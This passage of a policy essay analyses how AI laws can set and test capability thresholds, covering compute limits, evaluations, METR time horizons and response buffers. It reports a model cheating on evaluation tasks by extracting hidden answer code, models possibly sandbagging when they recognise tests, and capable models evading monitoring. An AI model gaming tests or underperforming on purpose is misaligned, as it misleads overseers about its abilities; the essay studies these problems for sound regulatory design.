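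A drafter also has to decide whether one capability is enough to trigger the rule. A model that finds software flaws may be much more dangerous if it can also pursue a long plan without direction. OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities might get around the restrictions and monitoring it relies on to control other risks. But a rule that requires both abilities will miss more of the dangerous models. If a test detects each ability 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, testers will find both in only 64 percent of the models that have both. A rule that requires either ability would detect 96 percent of those models, but models with only one ability would also trigger it. Requiring either makes more sense when the safeguards impose little burden or when someone could easily add the missing ability with outside tools.

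Finally, a threshold can be based on what a model can do or on what testers have seen it do. Successful demonstrations give developers and regulators concrete evidence to discuss, but OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. The rule therefore needs to specify both the capability and the standard of proof for showing that a model has it.

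The standard of evidence can change when a rule takes effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It tightened its controls and paused internal work that did not meet them. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. A rule that required this conclusion would have applied almost a month later than one that applied when the company could not rule out the Critical level.

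### Automating AI research

AI research is the hardest capability to turn into a threshold because it isn't tied to one specific harmful event. AI might improve AI so quickly that other dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them, or people might lose control of the systems. Developers also want this capability, unlike the ability to help terrorists.

Karnofsky offers two alternative conditions. AI could do all the work of the main research teams at a top company for a similar total cost, or it could lead to dramatically faster progress than in 2022–2024. OpenAI's Critical level can also be met in either of two ways, by a superhuman research agent or by a model that makes a generation of improvement take one-fifth of the time it took in 2024.

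These conditions can lead to very different results. Suppose AI can do every research task almost instantly, but those tasks originally took up only half the time between generations, and the rest goes to training runs that nobody can shorten. New generations would then arrive only twice as fast, so a test of research ability would trigger the rule while a fivefold speed requirement would not. A fivefold speedup would be possible only if the automated tasks had originally taken up at least 80 percent of the time.

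A speedup is also hard to attribute to AI, because progress may accelerate when a company buys more chips or hires more researchers, and nobody can run an identical company without AI for comparison. A rule based on speed may also trigger too late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long an accelerated generation would take, and requires the pace to be sustainable for several months. If the company waited three months to confirm this, about three new generations could appear before the rule was triggered.

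The requirement for full automation is ambiguous too. OpenAI describes the Critical level as full automation, but a model could meet the speed condition while people still directed the research. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous" self-improvement was not happening, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported. That does not settle whether a model has reached the Critical level.

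OpenAI's High level could give an earlier warning, because it applies while AI is still an assistant. To measure how much the assistant contributes, a company could randomly allow researchers to use AI on some tasks and not on others. This would show how much time AI saved on those tasks, but the company would still have to judge how much faster its research was progressing overall.

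## Compute and company size as stand-ins for capability

Because capabilities are hard to test, legislators often tie a developer's obligations to a stand-in, such as a threshold for training compute, spending or revenue. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, would need about a thousand years at full speed to perform that many operations.

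### Why legislators count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for compute. Developers have to budget for training, so they know roughly how many operations they will use before they start. A regulator can therefore require good security during training, before anyone can test the finished model. A compute threshold is also hard to evade. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas it might be able to make a model fail a particular test without losing much ability. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26.

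*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, compares triggers by when the figure becomes available, how much people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two. Outsiders can sometimes check it too, since Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or data. But a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to confirm its usage, and Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may need some way to monitor its computers. They also warn that if companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may do nothing, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

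The main weakness of compute is that it measures risk only indirectly. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start with the rule's purpose and choose a threshold to match, but they accept that any threshold favours what people can measure, even when the risk is only partly measurable. Heim and Koessler describe compute as three steps away from risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. If each of these correlations were 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

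### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already report it in their accounts. A revenue threshold makes sense for sparing small firms paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because a small company can build a very capable model, as China's DeepSeek did, and because such measures may also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Revenue may also lag behind capability, since a developer earns no sales from a model it uses only internally. If a law requires both high compute and high revenue, it does not cover a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and no customers.

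Spending on training is more closely tied to a model than company size is. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. But developers pay different prices for the same computation, so the same spending can produce very different models.

### How a fixed line decays

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that once required 10^26 FLOP will require only 10^25 FLOP after ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years. This takes about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and about 1.3 years if *g* is 6.

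Nobody knows *g* precisely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability to estimate how quickly developers were reaching the same level with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter essay, lists their estimates beside others, including a 2024 figure of 3 times a year, and adds the author's best guess. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the minimum compute used to reach each capability level fell among models from 2023–2025. The median across levels was 16 times a year, while an average using the author's weights was 60 times.

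| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Time for a tenfold decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, as listed by Epoch AI | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1 year |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) | 9 months |

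The estimates partly measure different things. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, while the later estimates include some of the gains from further training. The data are also limited, because companies often do not disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI mentions one calculation that gave an absurd figure of 30,000 times a year. Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is.

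Epoch AI's author nevertheless thinks that progress of several times a year is plausible, because different methods agree on that much. Even the lowest central estimate would be a serious problem for a fixed compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) traces the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 2023. At 3 times a year, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. At 10 times a year, it would achieve what took 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times as much.

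This decay matters mainly for developers that follow the leaders, because the leaders usually use the most compute and will probably be above the line when they first reach a dangerous capability. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, others could reach the capability with 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, they could do so after 2 years. Regulators would have that long to lower the line or prepare society's defences.

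Smaller developers may not benefit from the full rate of progress. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a newer model design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at a very small scale, but 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. If this pattern holds at larger scales, developers far below the line gain less than the averages suggest. But the experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute in a modern training run.

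A spending threshold becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this makes each dollar go 3.9 times as far every year, so the same spending goes ten times as far after about 1.7 years. Cheaper chips also let more developers afford to cross a compute threshold, though they don't change what 10^25 FLOP can achieve.

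### What the count leaves out

Developers can also make a model more capable after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, since later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more. They expected post-training improvements to be gradual and unlikely to match the gains from orders of magnitude more compute. Developers have since introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI reports that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about 10 times more training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini score 2.16 and 2.29 at their high settings, while its much larger GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. A gain equivalent to 10 times more compute doesn't clearly refute the 2024 forecast, but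 it is as large as the difference between 10^25 and 10^26.

Reasoning also moves some computation from training to use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts. A count of training compute leaves out this extra computation because it happens after training. A developer or user can add more capability by connecting the model to tools and a lasting memory.

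Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. If a developer could do the same with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Modern general-purpose models may not compress so well, and distillation works only after someone has trained the larger model. The AI Act's recitals recommend counting the compute used to generate training data, which would close some of this gap. They do not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which may belong to another company.

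A compute threshold also produces false alarms. A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on a model that only makes video, or on a chatbot with poor training data, and exceed the threshold with a model that couldn't help anyone make a weapon. The threshold can also miss specialised biology tools, which Heim and Koessler report generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to include these tools would cover a large number of developers.

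### Size first, then tests

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The regulator could require a few precautions, such as stronger security, before the results were in, but the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

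This design answers some of the criticism of compute thresholds. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls such thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable. Her objection is strong against a law that uses compute alone to determine safeguards, but weaker against one that uses it only to determine who must test. Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that compute works best as a cheap initial screen, if legislators use it at all.

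Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Twenty models are above the compute line, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The tests detect 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones.

| | Compute line, then tests | Tests for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 20 | 100 |
| Dangerous models found | 6.4 | 8 |
| Dangerous models missed | 3.6 | 2 |
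| Harmless models flagged | 1.2 | 9 |

The compute line avoids 80 tests and 7.8 false alarms, but it misses an average of 1.6 additional dangerous models. Better tests can clear more of the harmless models above the line and find more of the dangerous ones, but they cannot find the two dangerous models below it, because nobody has to test those. Legislators should therefore set the line fairly low if testing is cheap. They can set it higher if testing is expensive, provided they have another way to find small models that cause concern.

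### Keeping the line current

Legislators can let an agency change the threshold. The AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the compute threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

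An agency may also find it hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since smaller training runs produce more capable models. But they also bring more small developers above any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler would also raise it if regulators learned that the models it covers pose little risk. An agency that wants to reduce its workload could therefore make a reasonable case for raising the threshold even as the models below it become more dangerous.

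Fixed review dates make delay harder. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether the compute threshold needs to change. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold that the agency corrects every two months becomes outdated by a factor of about 1.5 between corrections, compared with 10 if the agency corrects it annually. However, frequent corrections might mean that a developer plans a training run below the threshold and finds itself above it before the run ends. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider trade-off: specific rules offer more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date sooner.

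A law could instead move the line automatically, for example by setting it at one-tenth of the largest training run so far. This keeps the number of covered developers manageable, but it ties the line to the leading developer's budget rather than to danger. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If the line rose at that rate while efficiency improved threefold a year, the models just below it would gain the equivalent of a twelvefold increase in compute every year. A model dangerous enough to need testing one year might fall outside the rule the next.

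Finally, a regulator can designate a single model whatever its size. Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's capabilities, training data and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the compute threshold. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk. These powers can bring in risky models that the threshold misses and exempt safe ones that it catches, but they depend on judgement. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that a trigger based on an expert panel's decision leaves companies with too much uncertainty, while a very specific test encourages them to manipulate it. Designation may also come late, because regulators must first know that a small model exists and have some reason to suspect it. If the developer has already published the weights, the regulator can impose new duties on the developer but cannot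 recall the copies.

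## Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold

Testers use four main kinds of evaluation to find out what a model can do, ranging from quick question sets to experiments that come close to the harmful act itself. In each kind, a model passes if it succeeds at the difficult or dangerous task, so a pass is the worrying result.

| Evaluation | Cost and duration | What a fail shows | What a pass shows |
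|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Cheap and quick, because a computer can mark the answers | The model probably lacks the capability | The model has relevant knowledge but may be unable to apply it |
| Simulated task | Months to design the hardest tasks, plus experts' time to set a human standard | The model probably cannot do the work alone, if testers got its best performance | The model can do well-defined work in a controlled setting |
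| Trial with people | Weeks or months of work, then months of analysis | The model gave these people little help, if the trial was large enough to tell | The model can help similar people with similar work |
| Limit evaluation | Up to about a year | The best available evidence that the capability is absent | The model may well have the capability |

### Question sets

Testers might give a model a set of questions, such as why an experiment failed or which step comes next in a laboratory procedure. Karnofsky recommends basing easy-to-run tests on tasks that a model would need to be able to do to pass a harder test. Failing the easier test is therefore good evidence that the model lacks the capability, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has it, as in his example of advice on weapons.

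In a hypothetical example, one model in ten is dangerous, and 95 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones pass a question set. Failing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent, while passing raises it only to 15 percent. If 70 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones pass a harder test, passing that test alone raises the chance from 10 percent to 61 percent.

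Easy tests stop being useful when harmless models pass them as often as dangerous ones. Researchers call a test saturated when models score close to the maximum. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly tests that companies used for biological risk became saturated. Models matched human experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for experts with internet access.

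Scores also depend on details of the test. In November 2026, Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned results can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are replaced with open ones. A rule triggered by a score therefore has to specify the test format as well.

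### Simulated tasks and time horizons

In a simulated task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, such as repairing a program. METR runs the best-known tests of this kind and reports the results as time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise, records how often the model succeeds, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the model spends on them.

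The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If a rule set its threshold at one hour without naming a success rate, nobody could say whether this model had crossed it.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. A 55 percent rise would take a model from 8 hours to 12.4, past a ten-hour threshold, without any change to the model.

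Testers also need tasks that the model fails, because otherwise they cannot tell where its ability ends. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Long tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to complete them too. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of expert work.

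The shortage worsened in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts.

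| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. With many more long tasks, METR could have lost those few and still made a useful estimate.

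If a rule took effect at 50 hours, Sol would be below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. No method is clearly right, because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the work, but might have done it honestly. Testers could repair the faulty tasks and run them again, but that would take time. A rule can at least specify the scoring method in advance, so that nobody chooses it after seeing the result.

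METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That may have been a reasonable judgement about Sol, but the trend is a poor guide to a model that improves much faster than its predecessors, which is the kind it is most important for a rule to catch.

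Simulated tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself listed: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few limit the model's resources or penalise its mistakes. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the results useful, so models may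 not soon relieve the shortage of good tests.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found a similar gap at the research group Epoch AI. She tested six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, although two of them led its index of AI capabilities. A rule about automating research could therefore produce a false alarm if it relied on coding tasks alone. The gap is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker may be able to retry easily. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

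### Trials with people

Testers can measure how much a model helps by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory skills that someone could misuse. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

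The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours. The paper came out six months after the last session.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

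Whether these results would trigger a rule depends on its wording.

| Condition in the rule | Result of the trial | Does the rule take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant rise in completion of the core sequence | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | No |
| Proof that models at least double success at a typical task | Best estimate of 1.42 times | No |
| At least an 80% probability that models raise success at a typical task | 85.5% probability | Yes |
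| Testers cannot rule out a doubling of success at a typical task | Interval reaches 2.62 times | Yes |

A threshold based on an absolute chance of success would not show clearly whether the model had crossed it either. Karnofsky suggested that a chance above 10 percent could count as substantial, but four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 13 percent.

The trial's main weakness was its small size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of people to complete the core sequence without models and 40.4 percent with them. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance would require more than 600 people, about four times as many as took part. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

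There are some signs that the models did help. People with models grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the benefit was much smaller than you might expect from the models' scores on written tests. Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, which a beginner may not notice.

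The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had about 156 hours, whereas a determined attacker might spend many months. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial did not measure how much help the more capable models of late 2026 would give.

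### Limit evaluations

A limit evaluation comes as close to the feared act as testers can safely get. For weapons, a model would have to guide an amateur through an entire project that is safe but as difficult as making the weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues was a step towards this, but its participants worked on separate tasks. For cyberattacks, Karnofsky suggests giving the model to experts like those in a moderately resourced state programme and asking them to break into organisations that have agreed to take part. The experts would take no sensitive information and explain how they got in. He cites a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

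A model that passes a limit evaluation may still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test differs from a real attack. But nobody has a harder practical test to find out. Karnofsky argues that people should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and apply the safeguards. A model's failure is reassuring only if the participants had enough time, skill and motivation to get the most from it.

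Developers cannot run a year-long test on every model they train. They can start with quick tests and move to longer ones only when a model does well on them, but this makes errors in the quick tests more serious. If a question set wrongly clears 5 percent of dangerous models, later tests cannot catch those models because they will never take them.

### Why test results can be wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In the laboratory trial, participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. More practised users might have got more help, although heavier users in the trial did no better at growing cells. Testers try to correct for weak elicitation by using better prompts and tools and by removing protections that an attacker might bypass. Partly for this reason, OpenAI gave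 METR a version of Sol without its usual guardrails. Testers can also set a buffer below the dangerous level to allow for later improvements.

If test questions appeared in a model's training data, the model can score well by repeating memorised answers, without being able to solve similar problems. Testers can keep questions private, write new ones for each model, or change the details of old ones and see whether the score falls. A large fall suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Human experts can also ask follow-up questions, which are harder to prepare for.

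Saturated tests need harder replacements, which take time to build. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), who leads policy work at METR, describes the organization's early attempt to create AI research tasks that would occupy an expert for a full working day. Models already did about as well as the experts had in their first two hours, so Painter expected that even these tasks might soon be too easy. Testers therefore need the next set of tasks ready before models pass the current one.

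Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found this in some scenarios and thinks it may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model might deliberately perform badly because someone instructed it to or because it was pursuing its own aim. Its failure would then be weak evidence of what it could do.

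Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about anything that might make the results misleading. Neither method is conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete and a developer may not know of the problem.

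More realistic tests and observation of real use can also help. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that in December 2026 OpenAI described combining fixed tests with monitoring and with AI agents that search for faults in a model's behaviour. The company considers the combination more convincing than any one method. These methods are better for studying how a model tends to behave than for finding the limits of what it can do, because ordinary work may never require a dangerous ability.

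### When testers "cannot rule out" a capability

For years, developers could argue that a model was safe because it failed dangerous tasks. Painter calls this an inability argument. To make it properly, a tester gives the model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail and then, rather than just listing the scores, explains why the dangerous capability would require success at tasks like those.

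Wide uncertainty barely weakens this argument when a model is far below the threshold. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the upper limit was less than six hours, and METR concluded that the model posed little additional risk from automated AI research. Sol's time horizon gave METR much less basis for such a conclusion, because the upper limit was 40 hours under its standard method and vastly higher when METR excluded the cheating.

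Models now often pass the easy tests before anyone has completed a hard one. Testers have then not shown that the model is dangerous, but they can no longer point to a failure that shows it is safe. They can therefore say only that they "cannot rule out" the capability, as OpenAI announced about Astra in August 2026.

If a rule treats an inconclusive result as if the model lacked the capability, developers have an incentive to stop after the cheap tests, because a more expensive test could only bring them new obligations. If the rule instead requires safeguards until someone rules the capability out, developers have a reason to pay for better tests, which might show that the safeguards are unnecessary. The second approach seems better for catastrophic harms, although it will produce more false alarms. How many are tolerable depends on the cost of the safeguards.

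Nobody can rule out a capability with complete certainty, so the rule has to specify how much evidence is enough. For example, it could require the upper limit of a 95 percent interval to lie below the threshold, using tests and a scoring method agreed in advance. With a threshold of 50 hours, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would easily meet this standard. Sol would meet it only if the rule counted cheating as failure and accepted an estimate that METR did not consider robust. The rule could also count a model as below the threshold if it fails a cheap test of something that the dangerous capability requires. Small developers with weak models would then not have to pay for laboratory trials.

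After a "cannot rule out" result, the rule could impose some safeguards temporarily and set a deadline for a harder test. It could immediately require stronger security and forbid publishing the weights, since nobody can reverse a theft or a publication. If the model could not complete the harder test, the developer could remove these safeguards. The full obligations would apply if the model passed or the deadline expired, so a developer would gain nothing by delaying the test.

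Developers may eventually run out of harder tests. Painter expects them to rely less on what a model cannot do and more on internal controls and monitoring that would keep a capable model from causing harm. For AI research, he suggests that rules might also use triggers such as how much people use the model or reports of incidents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises studying a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. This evidence comes from real work, so it is less artificial than test results, but it is available only after the developer has started using the model.

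## Whether the rule activates early enough

A reliable test doesn't protect people if the safeguards take effect too late. How early a rule must activate depends on how long the response takes and how much models improve in the meantime.

### Response time and the buffer

A model may reach the trigger the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next one. Somebody then has to interpret the results and declare that the model has reached the trigger. After that, the developer has to build any safeguards that aren't ready. Suppose a developer tests every 3 months, takes 2 months to interpret and declare, and needs 7 months to build the safeguards. Its response time, from the model reaching the trigger to the safeguards being ready, is then up to 12 months.

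Interpretation can take much longer than 2 months. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, so the delay probably did little harm in this case.

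Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months and the response takes *R* months. Capability then doubles *R*/*D* times during the response, growing by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*) before the safeguards work. The rule must therefore activate by the time capability reaches 1/2^(*R*/*D*) of the dangerous level.

| Doubling time | Buffer for a 6-month response | 12-month response | 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
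| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 17 times | 296 times |

Because the growth is exponential, a faster response greatly reduces the buffer a developer needs. At a 4-month doubling time, cutting the response from 12 months to 6 reduces the buffer from 8 times to 2.8 times.

A halt has a similar effect. If the developer stops improving its models as soon as someone declares that one has crossed the threshold, their capability grows only during the 5 months of testing and interpretation. The buffer then needs to be only a factor of 2.4, however long the safeguards take to build. But a halt at one company does not slow its competitors.

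### What "eight times" means

The formula needs a measure that can double, and the usual choice is METR's time horizon. Suppose a rule's drafters consider a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The rule would activate at 5 hours with an 8-fold buffer, and at about 2 hours and 20 minutes with a 17-fold buffer.

"Eight times" refers only to the length of the tasks. A model with a 5-hour horizon isn't one-eighth as dangerous as a model with a 40-hour horizon, and it may be unable to do any important part of a 40-hour attack. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares AI measures with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size.

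In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

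METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In less than a year, leading models passed through the range of task lengths where gains are easier, so the growth rate since 2024 may overstate how quickly they will improve on longer tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 4-month doubling time, that shift corresponds to almost 5 months of warning. A drafter can therefore be more confident about how wide the buffer should be than about where to put it.

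### Measured growth rates

In January 2026, METR published doubling times that depend heavily on the starting year. The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time from 2024 is 109 days instead of 89. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take 8 hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

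The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

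| Measurement | Doubling time | Buffer for a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, software tasks since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

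A drafter who set a buffer of 2.8 times in November would have expected 12 months of warning. At the February rate, the same buffer gives 7 months, so the safeguards would arrive 5 months late.

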